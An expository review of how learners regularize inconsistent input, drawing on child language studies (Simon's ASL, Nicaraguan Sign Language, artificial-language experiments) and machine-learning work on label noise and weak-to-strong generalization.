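# How learners can exceed inconsistent teachers: evidence from language regularization and machine learning

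## What does it mean for a learner to exceed its teacher?

Children and machine-learning models often have to learn from sources that make mistakes. A child may learn a language from parents who came to it late and use its grammar inconsistently. An engineer may train a large model on labels that a smaller, less accurate model produced. Quite often, the learner ends up better than its source. Singleton and Newport (2004), in *When learners surpass their models*, described a deaf boy, Simon, who learned all his American Sign Language from his parents but signed much more regularly than they did. Machine-learning researchers report a similar result, which they call weak-to-strong generalization, when a capable model learns from a weaker model's labels.

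In these cases, the learner has only the teacher's behaviour to learn from, including the errors. So if the learner ends up closer to the rule than the teacher is, something besides the data must have helped. That same factor could also lead a learner to a neat rule that nobody intended.

### Rules, teachers and errors

The *intended rule* is the rule of the full language or task that a teacher's behaviour imperfectly reflects, such as the grammar of American Sign Language as fluent signers use it, or the correct labelling of a set of photographs. The teacher doesn't need to know the rule, as long as the rule exists and the teacher's behaviour bears some relation to it.

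An *inconsistent teacher* uses the right form or label only some of the time, with nothing in the context to predict when. Hudson Kam and Newport (2009), in *Getting it right by getting it wrong*, describe this inconsistency in speakers who use a form in only some of the contexts that call for it. Native speakers seldom talk this way, but people who learned a language as adults often do, and may switch between the correct form, an incorrect one and no form at all.

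Most variation in speech is *lawful variation*, which follows patterns that competent speakers control. For example, English speakers say both "walking" and "walkin'", but they say "walkin'" more in fast or casual talk. A learner who removed this variation would get the language wrong. Children do learn it. *Adults regularize variation when linguistic cues suggest low input reliability* (Chen and Schuler) describes the linguist Labov's case of a seven-year-old, David, who sometimes dropped the last consonant of words like "west" and "sand". Like his parents, he did so more often in casual conversation, and more often before consonants such as "b" or "s" than before vowels.

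A *random error* is one that nothing in the situation predicts. A *systematic error* recurs in the same kind of case, so a learner can pick it up as if it were a rule. A tired annotator who occasionally mislabels a photograph makes random errors, while one who believes that every husky is a wolf makes systematic ones. When one language model labels data for another, the errors depend on the particular example. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) consider such errors much harder to deal with than mistakes spread evenly over the data.

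### Matching and maximizing

If a teacher uses the right form 70% of the time and a single wrong form the other 30%, unpredictably, a learner can use each form as often as the teacher did. Psychologists call this *probability matching*, and it makes the learner right 70% of the time, the same as the teacher. A learner can instead always use the teacher's most frequent form, which is called *maximizing*. This learner is right every time and so exceeds the teacher, with no more information than the learner who matches.

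Suppose instead that the learner's job is to predict what the teacher will do next. The matcher is correct when learner and teacher both choose the right form (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) or both choose the wrong one (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), which adds up to 58% of the time. The maximizer is correct 70% of the time. The same calculation applies to an old kind of experiment in which people guess which of two lights will flash next. Hudson Kam and Newport note that adults in these experiments usually match, although this makes their guesses less accurate.

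Many learners fall between the two, using the most common form more often than the teacher did but not always. Language researchers call any such shift *regularization*: it makes the output more consistent than the input.

If the teacher uses the right form only 40% of the time and a single wrong form the other 60%, the maximizer always produces the wrong form, while the matcher is still right 40% of the time. If the right form stays at 40% but the rest is split among three wrong forms at 20% each, the maximizer is again always right.

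| Teacher's usage | Matcher is right | Matcher predicts teacher | Maximizer is right | Maximizer predicts teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right form 70%, one wrong form 30% | 70% | 58% | 100% | 70% |
| Right form 40%, one wrong form 60% | 40% | 52% | 0% | 60% |
| Right form 40%, three wrong forms 20% each | 40% | 28% | 100% | 40% |

The teacher is right equally often in the last two rows, and the maximizer goes from always wrong to always right. What counts is whether the right form is the most frequent one. (Note also that the maximizer predicts the teacher better than the matcher does in every row, including the row where it is wrong every time. Success at prediction gives it no hint that anything is amiss.)

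Young children behave much as the table would suggest. In *Learning a Language from Inconsistent Input*, Austin, Schuler and colleagues (2022) taught five- and six-year-olds small artificial languages in which a short, meaningless word followed each noun. When one word followed 60% of nouns and another followed 40%, at random, the children used the more common word 73% of the time and the other about a quarter of the time. In another language, the most common word also had a 40% share, but its competitors were one word at 20% and ten more at 4% each. The children used that 40% word 81% of the time. How often they used a word with a 40% share therefore depended heavily on the words it competed with.

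### When the right form comes out ahead

Whether a teacher's errors spread across several wrong forms or concentrate on one depends on how the errors arise. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) analyses the case most favourable to the learner, in which the teacher picks at random among $n$ possible outputs with probability $\rho$ and otherwise gives the right one. If only one output is right, it appears with frequency $1-\rho+\rho/n$ and each wrong one with frequency $\rho/n$. With $n=4$ and $\rho=0.8$, as in the last row of the table, the teacher guesses four times in five but still produces the right form 40% of the time and each wrong form 20%. The right form leads each wrong form by $1-\rho$, so it remains the most frequent unless the teacher always guesses.

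Blind guessing of this sort can never produce the 40/60 teacher, because that teacher must favor one particular wrong form. The errors can still be random in their timing, but they all use that same form.

In the same analysis, a learner exceeds its teachers if its outputs, scored by some outside measure of quality, have a higher average score across the inputs than those of the best teacher. Zhang and colleagues prove that a learner that perfectly reproduces its teachers' pooled behaviour can never do this if every teacher contributes equally on every input, because its score is then the average of theirs. A model that generates text or moves in a game can get past this limit if its *temperature*, the setting that controls how strongly it favours its most likely output, is lowered. At a temperature of 1, the model draws outputs in the proportions it has learned, which is matching. Near 0,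 it maximizes, and with the noisy teacher above it then does better than its source.

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) tested how many errors a learner can tolerate in its training labels. They trained networks to read handwritten digits from data with 20 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. They then skewed the false labels towards particular wrong digits. Accuracy stayed close to what it had been with evenly spread errors until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the right one.

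Scattered errors can also come from having many teachers. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 experts, each of whom was right about only 20% of a set of invented facts and held a fixed false belief about each of the rest. A language model trained on all their writings answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most likely answer, but only about 20% when it sampled answers in proportion to their probability. Each expert's errors were systematic, and they became noise in the combined data only because the experts had no particular reason to make the same ones. Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share their misconceptions.

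### Consistency and correctness

A learner can therefore be judged separately on *consistency*, which is whether it does the same thing in the same circumstances, and on *correctness*, which is how well its output matches the intended rule.

Consistency is the easier of the two to measure. Austin and colleagues use entropy, $H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of the $i$-th form. Entropy is 1 for a speaker who uses two forms equally often, about 0.88 for the 70/30 teacher, and 0 for the maximizer in every row of the table, because it depends only on how often each form is used, not on which form is right. The artificial languages had a more frequent form but no right one, so those experiments can show that children regularize but not that regularizing brings them closer to the truth.

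In real families, a learner can meet one standard without meeting the other. Simon's parents mostly used a handshape for vehicles that is not typical of American Sign Language, and Hudson Kam and Newport report that he adopted this wrong handshape and used it consistently. The same approach served him well elsewhere. Late-learning parents tend to use one form more than any other, and Austin and colleagues describe that form as typically, though not always, the correct one. A child who maximizes relies on the parents' most frequent form being correct but cannot check whether it is.

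Agreement with the teacher is also easy to mistake for correctness. *Training Lightweight Gaze Models without Target Gaze Annotation* (2026) has an example from models that estimate where a person in a picture is looking. Two students had errors of 0.174 and 0.172 when scored against the kind of labels they were trained on. These errors were lower than the 0.210 of a student trained on the dataset's own annotation, but they showed only that the two students fitted their teachers well. Measuring a student's accuracy requires comparing it with annotated data, though a small sample is enough.

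### Which cases belong together

So far the learner has kept a single tally of forms. Real learners keep many tallies, and whether they exceed the teacher depends heavily on how they divide up the cases. *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and DNN* (2018) reports that an image-recognition network tends to give a new image the label that is most common among the training examples that resemble it. If so, the right label has to lead within each group of similar examples, and a large overall lead doesn't help in a group where the teacher is usually wrong.

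Suppose a teacher uses form A with 70% of nouns and form B with the other 30%, and the B nouns are all names of animals. A learner that treats all nouns alike and picks the most frequent form will always say A. A learner that counts animal names separately will reproduce the teacher's usage exactly. Which learner has done better depends on whether the language really has a special form for animals. If it does, the first learner has lost a real distinction. If B was a systematic error, the first learner has recovered the intended rule and the second has learned the mistake.

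The teacher behaves identically in both stories, so seeing more of that behaviour would not help a learner tell them apart. A learner that gets the answer right must be using other evidence about the language or an expectation about what its rules are like.

### What the learner brings

Such an expectation is called an *inductive bias*, which is anything that makes a learner prefer one generalization over another that fits the data equally well. A learner may be biased toward grouping animal nouns with other nouns or toward treating them separately. When a modeller expresses a bias as probabilities assigned to hypotheses before seeing any data, it is called a *prior*.

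A language model gets much of its bias from earlier training. In *pretraining*, developers train it on an enormous body of text, usually by having it predict the next word. In *fine-tuning*, they train it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. The answers to those examples normally come from people or an answer key, but they can also come from another model, which then acts as the student's teacher. Burns and colleagues describe two possible results when the teacher is weaker than the student. The student could learn to imitate the teacher, errors included, because it is trained to match the teacher's labels. Or the labels could draw out knowledge the student already has from pretraining.

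(Readers who come from machine learning will know "regularization" as something else, commonly a penalty that discourages a network from using large weights. That device is a *weight penalty*. It may influence which rule a network learns, but it is not the same thing as making variable input more consistent.)

Researchers disagree about what the bias is in children. Perkins and Hunter (2026), in *Modeling Regularization in Language Acquisition as Noise-Tolerant Grammar Selection*, describe two candidates. One is a general preference for consistency, which pushes any form's probability towards 0 or 1, regardless of which form it is. The other is an expectation that strict rules of particular kinds underlie the data, with noise on top. Either can account for what children do in a typical artificial-language experiment. The two differ when the surface pattern is misleading, as it can be for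 an infant who hears "Which dog is she chasing?" and has to work out that English normally puts the object after the verb. A learner that only prefers consistency has no reason to choose the true rule over another consistent one. A learner that expects the right kind of rule might find it even in messy data, but would presumably be misled if its expectations were wrong. So the question, for both children and models, is which biases produce the improvement over the teacher, and whether those biases lead to the true rule or only to a consistent one.

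## What happens when children learn a language from people who make errors in it?

As far as the researchers could tell, Simon's only source of American Sign Language (ASL) was his parents, who were both deaf and had both learned it after the age of 15. Newport (2016), in *Statistical language learning*, cites an estimate that only 5–10% of deaf signers are native users of ASL, and many deaf children learn it from late-learning parents without ever meeting a native signer. By contrast, a hearing child whose parents speak the local language badly can pick up the correct forms from neighbours or at school, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement was the child's own doing.

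Late learners tend to keep their errors. *American Sign Language Syntax and Analogical Reasoning Skills* describes a study of 30 adults who had used ASL daily for at least 30 years. Those who first encountered sign language after age 12 had almost no trouble with basic word order, but they left out parts of signs that the grammar requires and were inconsistent across test items that required the same part. They also produced "frozen" signs, which a person memorizes whole and does not adjust to the context. So Simon's parents were unlikely to become fluent while he was growing up.

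### The test

Singleton and Newport tested Simon at age seven on ASL's verbs of motion. Each of these verbs is a single sign with several meaningful parts, or *morphemes*. To describe a car driving uphill past a tree, for example, a signer shapes one hand to represent a vehicle and moves it upward, while the other hand represents the tree. The movement shows the path and manner of travel, the placement of the hands shows where the objects are, and each handshape shows the kind of object.

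A signer can get one of these parts right and another wrong. In this kind of test, people watch short films of moving objects and describe them in sign, and researchers score each morpheme separately. Singleton and Newport scored the movement, the location and two kinds of handshape, one for the moving object (the "central object") and one for whatever it moves in relation to (the "secondary object"). They compared Simon with his parents and with eight children whose parents were native signers.

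The figures below come from a paper by the mathematicians Mandelshtam and Komarova, who later fitted a learning model to Simon's results. Their paper has the same main title as Singleton and Newport's.

| What the researchers measured | Simon's parents | Simon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct motion and location morphemes | about 65–75% | about 20 points higher |
| Correct handshapes for secondary objects | 43% and 37% | 59% |
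| Correct handshape for "plane" | 44% and 11% | 67% |
| Wrong handshape for "vehicle" | 67% and 47% | 73% |

On motion and location, Simon did about as well as the eight children of native signers. Newport summarizes the result as 70–75% correct for his parents and almost 90% for Simon.

A maximizer would have scored 100% wherever the parents' most common form was correct, so Simon seems not to have fully maximized. But the children of native signers had much more consistent teachers and scored about the same. Simon's remaining errors may just be the ones that seven-year-olds make with a complicated set of verbs. If so, his underlying rules could have been more regular than his score suggests.

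### Vehicles and planes

Simon had much more trouble with handshapes. He was more accurate than both parents on secondary objects but was still wrong about 40% of the time, and on central objects he was no more accurate overall than they were.

ASL signers represent a vehicle by extending the thumb and first two fingers. Simon's parents more often used a flat hand turned on its edge, the father 67% of the time and the mother 47%. Simon used this wrong handshape 73% of the time, although it made up 57% of his input if he saw each parent sign equally often.

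This error is the best evidence of where Simon's signing came from. If he had been learning from fluent signers, he should have moved toward the correct handshape, but he moved away from it. Hudson Kam and Newport report that Singleton and Newport also concluded that he was regularizing his parents' system.

(Hudson Kam and Newport's word "consistently" is a generous description of 73%. That figure is only six points above his father's rate, so if Simon watched his father more than his mother, he changed his input less than the 57% average suggests. On any split between the parents, though, he used the wrong handshape more than they did.)

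The result for "plane" went the other way. One parent used the correct handshape 44% of the time and the other 11%, for an average of 28%, but Simon used it 67% of the time. He could have done this without recovering a rule that his parents mostly broke, because the correct handshape could still have been their most common one if the other 72% was split among at least three alternatives. Mandelshtam and Komarova offer this kind of explanation, which is plausible because there are many ways to get a handshape wrong, but the percentages don't prove it. Of Simon's results, this one gives the most reason to suspect that he had outside help, but a fluent signer would presumably have shown him the right handshape for vehicles too.

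Singleton and Newport also suggested that Simon was late in learning handshapes, and at seven was still performing like a much younger child of native signers. Hudson Kam and Newport (2005), in *Regularizing Unpredictable Variation*, note that even children with fluent parents learn this part of ASL quite late. Some handshapes name a category, such as vehicles, while others combine several morphemes to describe an object's size and shape. Simon did worse on the descriptive ones. If a handshape has three morphemes and a child has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, the child will get the whole handshape right only 73% of the time.

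If he is merely late, he should catch up, but if he has adopted his parents' wrong handshape, he has no reason to drop it, and more time with them would only give him more evidence for it.

Some of what Simon did is hard to describe as using the most common form more often. Singleton (1989), in *Restructuring of language from impoverished input*, studied his sign order and verb inflection at age nine. His parents used some ASL forms only in narrow patterns and omitted others. Simon used the same forms as they did, but in broad, systematic patterns of his own. Singleton took this to mean that he was analysing his input as a whole and building an integrated system from it. If so, he was working out which uses belonged together as well as which form to prefer.

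### What one child can establish

Simon's case shows that children don't always reproduce the inconsistency they see. But one case can't show how many children would do the same, or rule out that Simon had an unusual gift for language. It also can't show what he would have done with different parents, so the eight comparison children are important. The parents' test scores are only a proxy for their seven years of signing at home, which may have been better or worse.

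Ross and Newport addressed some of these doubts by following Simon over time and studying three more deaf children, whose hearing parents had learned ASL late. According to Hudson Kam and Newport, such parents sign even less consistently than Simon's did, and the children's signing was again much more regular than their input. This makes it less likely that Simon was an exception. But the total is still only four children, and in 2009 Hudson Kam and Newport still listed the full paper as "in preparation".

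Such families are becoming more common as more hearing parents learn a sign language for a deaf child. *Language and Cognitive Development in Bimodal Bilingual Deaf Children in Hearing Families* (2025) reports on a study of children in hearing families. Those who encountered ASL by six months of age had vocabularies similar to a control group's. That is encouraging, but it differs from what Simon achieved. A child can't regularize a sign that nobody uses, so vocabulary depends more than consistency does on what the parents know. Researchers also know little about how much or how well these parents sign, and without a record of the parents' errors, they can't tell whether the children surpassed them.

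### Many inconsistent teachers

Simon had two teachers, but other children grow up in communities where nearly every adult learned the language late. The errors these children hear vary from speaker to speaker as well as from sentence to sentence.

Hudson Kam and Newport describe a study by Kotsinas of children in Stockholm's immigrant communities who learned Swedish mainly from their parents and other immigrants. The adults' Swedish varied considerably, but the children's was more consistent. Forms that the adults used some of the time were becoming regular parts of the children's grammar. The children still did not speak like ethnic Swedes. Some later learned Standard Swedish at school, after their own variety had settled.

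This resembles the case of the vehicle handshape, but across a neighbourhood. The children can't simply have copied native speakers, whose Swedish was different. The evidence is weaker than the evidence from Simon in another respect, because no one can match each child's speech to the speech that child heard. The children may also have learned from one another, so a form that a few of them regularized could then have become ordinary input for the rest.

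The right target for the children is also less obvious here. They only partly recovered the Standard Swedish rule, but they may have made no mistakes by the standards of their own community's speech.

A new language may have no established standard for children to recover. When people who share no language have to communicate, they often develop a *pidgin*, which has a small vocabulary and little grammar. A *creole* has a larger vocabulary, more grammar and usually native speakers. Some creoles grow out of pidgins, although others arise without a stable pidgin stage.

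The early contact language of Hawaii shows how varied children's input can be. Hudson Kam and Newport cite Bickerton and Givón's finding that most speakers usually put the subject first, then the verb, then the object, but Japanese speakers sometimes put the verb last and Filipino speakers sometimes put it first. A speaker's native language predicted which alternative order they would use, but not when. A child who listened to everyone would have heard the usual order from both groups and each competing order from only some speakers, so the usual order would have had a larger lead than in any one speaker's sentences.

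Sankoff and other researchers compared adult learners of Tok Pisin, a contact language of Papua New Guinea, with its first generation of native speakers. They found that the adults used grammatical forms in only some of the contexts that called for them, and had several ways of expressing the same meaning. The native speakers were more predictable. For instance, they put the word "i" before verbs in the same places as their elders did, but how often they used it depended on the kind of sentence. Hudson Kam and Newport note similar findings for Solomon Islands Pijin, a related language.

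These comparisons show that a language became more regular around the time children began to learn it natively, but not that children alone made it regular. Some of the adults' variation correlated with age, sex or region, so part of what looked like noise in the community was predictable, although each person's speech still varied unpredictably a good deal. Adults were also the majority of learners in the early years of many creoles, and many specialists think adults supplied most of the grammatical forms. Aitchison went further and suggested that adults are mainly responsible for making them regular.

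Adults can simplify a language. Klein and Perdue described an Italian speaker learning German who used the same articles with every noun. German articles vary by rule, according to the noun's gender, so he was removing a real distinction. He also often left the article out, an inconsistency typical of late learners. Hudson Kam and Newport argue that inventing a form and making it regular are separate achievements, so adults could do the first and children much of the second. The Tok Pisin evidence fits this view but can't establish it, because the researchers compared groups of speakers and did not track individual children and the language they heard.

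### Nicaraguan Sign Language

Deaf children in Nicaragua had even less language to learn from. Before the 1970s, deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with one another and no common sign language. Many communicated through *homesigns*, gesture systems that a deaf child develops within a hearing family. A school in Managua opened in 1977 with 25 deaf students, and by 1983 it and a vocational school served more than 400. The teachers tried to teach lip-reading and spoken Spanish, with little success. But the students gestured to one another on the buses and in the school grounds, and a new sign language began to form. New students each year learned it from students who were still creating it.

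Senghas and Coppola, in *Children Creating Language* (2001), asked which signers were adding the grammar. They studied 24 signers, 13 who had joined the community by 1983 and 11 who joined later. Each watched a two-minute cartoon and told the story to a deaf peer. The researchers counted *spatial modulations*, in which a signer moves a sign toward or away from a particular place instead of making it in front of the chest. Signers can use these to show that several signs concern the same person. If a signer directs both "see" and "pay" to the same spot on the left, the man who was seen is also the man who was paid. But signers also shift location for other reasons, such as introducing a new topic or setting a rhythm.

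Signers who had joined by about age six produced 1.5 modulations per verb, compared with 0.7 for those who had joined after age ten. The later cohort used modulations to mark the same person or thing 0.88 times per verb, up from 0.63 in the earlier cohort, while their other uses of modulation did not increase (0.40, compared with 0.48). Only people who had joined by age ten showed this increase. The later cohort had been signing for an average of 8 years, compared with 14 for the earlier cohort, so longer practice can't explain the difference.

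This differs from the change in Simon's verbs of motion. A learner who only used a common device more often would have produced more modulations of every kind. These children increased one use and left the others alone, which tied the form more closely to a particular meaning. They did not invent the device or this use of it, since their input contained examples of both. Homesign is a clearer case of children adding structure that nobody showed them. Senghas and Coppola cite studies by Goldin-Meadow and Mylander in which deaf children with no sign language put their gestures in regular orders that did not appear in their mothers' gestures.

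The Nicaraguan samples were small. Each comparison within an age group involved only eight people, and the differences were barely significant on a one-tailed test. Signers can also point two related signs to the same place by chance, so the researchers had to assume that this happened equally often in both cohorts. They also couldn't observe what a particular child saw in 1985, so they used the older cohort's signing as adults as a stand-in. *Creation through Contact*, a work on the language's origins, describes the conditions as "arguably unique", which is a reason to be cautious about applying the result elsewhere.

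Kocab, Senghas and Pyers (2022), in *From Seed to System*, found further changes between cohorts in the facial and body movements that accompany questions such as "who?" and "where?". They compared 34 signers from three successive cohorts with 16 hearing Nicaraguans who did not sign. Signers in every cohort favoured a furrowed brow, which was rare among the hearing people, although the researchers had expected signers to adopt the hearing people's most common movements. Use of the furrowed brow rose sharply between the first and second cohorts, and it became the regular marker of these questions.

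The second cohort could have come to favor the furrowed brow by increasing their use of the form that was already most common among the signers they learned from. But if signers first took the furrowed brow from hearing people's gestures, this can't explain how it became the most common form, because it wasn't the most common among hearing people. Kocab and colleagues also tested whether it had an early advantage because hearing people held it longer or timed it more closely with the question word, and found that they did neither.

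## When do people regularize inconsistent input, and when do they reproduce it?

With an invented language, researchers can decide exactly what learners hear and how often each form appears. They couldn't change what Simon saw his parents sign, and nobody recorded all of it. Hudson Kam and Newport invented a language for two experiments published in 2005, and later studies have borrowed much of the design.

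### A language with one unreliable word

The language had 51 words, including 36 nouns and 12 verbs. Each sentence began with the verb, and a *determiner*, a short word like English "the", could follow a noun. Everything was regular except whether the determiner appeared. One group of adults heard it after every noun. Other groups heard it after 75%, 60% or 45% of nouns, and nothing about the noun, the sentence or the scene predicted when. Each sentence came up three times and could have a determiner one time but not the next.

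The learners were 40 English-speaking students, ten in each group. In six sessions of just under half an hour, they watched films of moving toys, heard a sentence about each one and repeated it aloud. Nobody explained the grammar. In a final session, they heard only the verb and completed the sentence for a new scene. They also rated new sentences on a four-point scale. Some had the determiner in the right place, some had no determiner, and some had it wrongly placed before the noun.

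On average, each group used determiners about as often as it had heard them. But a group of ten would also average 60% if six people always used determiners and four never did, so the researchers looked at individuals too. Of the 27 people who heard inconsistent input and learned enough nouns to take the speaking test, one nearly always used determiners and three almost never did. The other 23 varied, as their input had. The more often people had heard nouns without determiners, the higher they rated such sentences.

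(The adults did add one faint pattern. In the 45% group, people used the determiner about 21 percentage points more often on the second mention of a noun than on the first. This may be an echo of English, in which "a dog" becomes "the dog".)

For the second experiment, Hudson Kam and Newport cut the language to 17 words with a single determiner and taught it in person, using toys. The experimenter told the children that she didn't speak "Sillyspeak" either, so that they wouldn't expect her to answer questions about it. Fifteen children (average age six) and eight adults completed the study. About half of each age group heard the determiner after every noun in a sentence, and the rest heard it after 60% of them.

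On average, children and adults again did not differ significantly. But five of the seven children in the 60% group followed a rule with at most one exception, compared with two of the four adults. This difference is far too small to establish anything by itself. It becomes statistically clear only if the adults from the first experiment replace these four, but those adults had learned a larger language from videotape.

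Only one of those five children always used the determiner, and the other four never did. If the determiner is the right form and the speaker often forgets it, these four children ended up further from the intended rule than their teacher. They may still have been maximizing, because the experimenter had first taught them the nouns alone, and with those lessons included, only 35% of the nouns they heard had a determiner. But two of the eight children in the fully consistent group also dropped the determiner, even though they had heard it after most nouns whether or not the lessons are counted.

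Children in the 60% group rated sentences with the determiner 3.5 out of 4 on average, and sentences without it 2.5. They rated sentences with a missing determiner no higher than sentences with a misplaced one, although they had often heard the determiner left out and had never heard it misplaced. Yet most of them left it out when they spoke.

### One main form and many rare ones

Simon's parents left things out and also used various wrong forms. In 2009, Hudson Kam and Newport tested whether this kind of variety makes adults regularize. All 60 adults in their first experiment heard a main determiner with 60% of nouns. For one group, the other 40% of nouns had no determiner. For the other groups, that 40% was split equally among 2, 4, 8 or 16 other determiners, so with 16, each appeared with only 2.5% of nouns.

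When the main form was sometimes left out but never replaced by another form, adults again used it about as often as they had heard it. When two other forms sometimes replaced it, adults used the main form a little more often than they had heard it, and this difference grew with the number of alternatives. With 16 alternatives, they used the main form almost 90% of the time. Many of them also kept using one or two of the rare forms, which differed from person to person.

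The researchers then tested whether these adults had heard the rare forms too seldom to learn them. They gave 11 more adults the same 18 determiners at almost exactly the same overall rates, but each noun always took the same one. These adults used the wrong determiner or none with only 16% of nouns, and their mistakes did not favour the two common determiners. This suggests that the first group regularized because the rare forms were unpredictable as well as rare.

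(This comparison may flatter the adults a little, since a person who always hears the same syllable after a noun can memorize the two as one long word. Several people in the 2005 study seem to have done this with the word for "bird".)

The third experiment compared 30 children with 16 adults, using at most four rivals. Among those with inconsistent input, 19 of 22 children spoke by a consistent rule, compared with 2 of 12 adults. The children's rules varied a lot:

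| What the child did | Number of children |
|---|---|
| Always used the main determiner | 8 |
| Never used a determiner | 8 |
| Always used the same rare determiner | 1 |
| Followed some other rule | 2 |
| Followed no rule | 3 |

One of the two children with "some other rule" used determiners only in sentences that had an object, and the other used them only after the object itself. Nothing in the input suggested either pattern. If the intended rule were to use the main determiner, only the eight children in the first row would have clearly exceeded their teacher. Most of the others were just as consistent, but they followed a different rule.

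Seven of the 22 children seem to be the same children reported in 2005, because the counts for that group are identical. The new evidence therefore comes from the other 15, who heard rival determiners, and 14 of them followed a rule.

### A simpler language

Austin and colleagues suspected that the children had responded in so many different ways because the language was hard. Their version had six nouns, each naming a puppet, which they taught partly through computer games. Every noun in a sentence had one of two determiners after it, so a child who left the determiner out could not be copying the sentences. Nine adults and fifteen children aged five and six heard one determiner with 67% of nouns and the other with 33%, at random.

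The adults used the main form 67% of the time and the children 86%. By the last day, 11 of the 15 children used it every time or all but once. This is much closer to what Simon did with most of his parents' signs, and it suggests that children favour the main form when they can learn the language well enough to find it.

Another 13 children heard the two determiners in the same 67/33 split overall, but four of the nouns always took the common one and two always took the other. These children did not regularize. On the last day they chose the correct determiner about 86% of the time with the four nouns and 81% with the other two. Young children can evidently learn and use a minority form if they have a cue to where it belongs.

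Children regularize variation less when something in the context predicts it, even imperfectly. Austin and colleagues describe a later study in which Hudson Kam gave children a determiner that followed 75% of subjects and 25% of objects. The children still made the language more regular, but significantly less so than when the determiner appeared at random. Samara and her co-workers found a similar effect when the speaker's identity made one form more likely. Predictability doesn't fully explain when children reproduce variation, though, because Chen and Schuler also cite a study in a natural setting where children learned variation that nothing predicted.

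Children's tendency to regularize seems to fade at around age seven. When the split was 60/40, seven- and eight-year-olds used the main form 60% of the time and adults 63%, while younger children used it 73% of the time, which was above the input. When the main form made up 40% of the input and had 11 rivals, the older children used it 49% of the time and adults 45%, compared with 81% for the younger children. But each group had only 8 to 16 members, and with the 60/40 split the difference between the younger children and adults was only marginally significant.

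The adults heard 11 rival forms but still used the main form 45% of the time, close to its 40% share of their input. This doesn't fit well with the idea that adults regularize whenever the alternatives are scattered across many forms. Austin and colleagues point to two differences from the earlier experiment with 16 rivals: the main form had a share of 40% rather than 60%, and one rival had a share of 20%. Adults may regularize only when the alternatives are scattered and the main form is also clearly more common than any of them.

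Young children may regularize when the correct form is much less frequent. Austin and colleagues cite the case of Sarah, a deaf girl in Ross's research who learned ASL from her hearing mother. Her mother produced the required parts of motion verbs only about 15% of the time, and the rest of her signing was highly variable. At age ten, Sarah produced the required parts 76% of the time.

### Guessing which light will flash

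Experimenters had found a similar difference between children and adults decades earlier, in the light-guessing tasks. Adults usually match when there are two lights, but Hudson Kam and Newport report that Gardner found a different result with three. When one light flashed 70% of the time and the other two 15% each, adults chose the most common light more than 70% of the time. In a similar experiment by Weir, half of the adults chose it at least 90% of the time. The most common light flashes equally often in both versions of the task, so the change must come from having more alternatives, each less frequent, as it did with the determiners. Adults also moved towards maximizing when the experimenters asked them to think about their score over a block of guesses instead of one guess at a time.

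Young children are more likely than adults to maximize, but the age at which they stop depends on the task. With two choices, Bever found that two- and three-year-olds strongly favoured the more frequent option and that four-year-olds hardly ever maximized. With three choices, other researchers found that children as old as seven still favoured the most frequent option. If harder tasks prolong the tendency, that could help explain why it lasts until about age six in language learning.

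Children in these experiments also invent patterns, such as repeatedly guessing left, middle, right. With the 70/15/15 lights, a child who does this will be right a third of the time, compared with 53.5% for a matcher ($0.7^2+0.15^2+0.15^2$) and 70% for a maximizer. Much like the children who used determiners only with objects, this child follows a regular pattern but does worse than an adult who copies the proportions.

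The parallel makes it less likely that regularizing is peculiar to language, although it doesn't settle what in the learner causes it.

### Unreliable speakers and familiar patterns

Adults who think a speaker makes mistakes have a reason not to copy all of the variation. According to Chen and Schuler, Perfors found that adults regularized more when they believed their examples came from an earlier participant who might have made errors, particularly when the rarer endings looked like typos.

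Chen and Schuler tried this with a more complicated written language. They taught 134 adults a word that marked plurals, with one version appearing 60% of the time and four others 10% each. Some people were told that the sentences came from the experimenter, and others that they came from a participant working under time pressure. For some, the rarer versions were unrelated to the main one (such as "po" and "su" beside "ka"), while for others they looked like typing errors ("kka" or "kq"). Neither being told about the time pressure nor seeing apparent typos made a significant difference alone, but people regularized more when they had both.

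In a second experiment, 79 adults listened to a speaker called Mari. The researchers described her either as a native speaker or as someone who had begun learning the language a month earlier and made a lot of mistakes. People believed the description and rated the beginner's command of the language much lower, but it had no detectable effect on how much they regularized. Whichever description they heard, people regularized more when the rare forms sounded like slips of the tongue, such as "ga" or "kwa" for "ka".

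Chen and Schuler's design can't show whether adults spotted errors and corrected them, or misheard "ga" as "ka" and reproduced what they thought they had heard. Chen and Schuler also scored people on whichever form each person used most, so their results show how consistent people were, not whether they recovered the main form.

Adults also bring expectations from the languages they know. Schumacher and Pierrehumbert (2021), in *Familiarity, consistency, and systematizing in morphology*, taught adults two ways of marking number. One marked the plural, as English does, and the other marked the singular, which is rare. People heard either one system all the time or a mixture in which the main system made up 87.5%, 75% or 62.5%. They then had to mark number on new words.

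Participants were more regular when the input was more consistent and when the main system was the familiar one. When the rare system was the main one, people differed widely. Some moved towards it, and some did not differ significantly from people who match the proportions in their input. Others regularized towards the familiar pattern even though they had heard it less, which a rule of picking the most frequent form would not predict. Averaging over the group would hide these differences, as it hid the children's rules in the 2005 study.

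Schumacher and Pierrehumbert describe two other studies in which adults did not always match their input. Wonnacott and Newport taught adults a language with two word orders, one twice as common as the other. The adults matched this ratio when using words they had practised, but regularized when using new words. Culbertson and her colleagues found that adults regularized orders of nouns, adjectives and numerals that are common in the world's languages, but not a rare one. Whether adults match therefore depends on what they are asked to say as well as what they have heard.

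### Conditions that favour regularizing

Most of these conditions make regularizing more likely but don't guarantee it, and researchers have tested some of them only in adults. Simon's home met the first three, at least for the signs where his parents used one main form and made scattered errors.

| Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The learner is younger than about seven | With a 67% main form, five- and six-year-olds used it 86% of the time and adults 67% (Austin and colleagues) |
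| Nothing predicts which form will appear | Children stopped regularizing when each noun had its own determiner (Austin and colleagues), as did adults (Hudson Kam and Newport) |
| One clear leader competes with many rare forms | With 16 rivals, adults raised a 60% form to almost 90% (Hudson Kam and Newport) |
| The rare forms resemble mistakes | Adults regularized more when rare spoken forms sounded like slips; in writing, they also needed a warning about the source (Chen and Schuler) |
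| The main pattern is already familiar | Adults were more regular with English-like plurals than with a rare system (Schumacher and Pierrehumbert) |
| The learner has to use new words | Adults regularized word order with new words but matched with practised ones (Wonnacott and Newport) |

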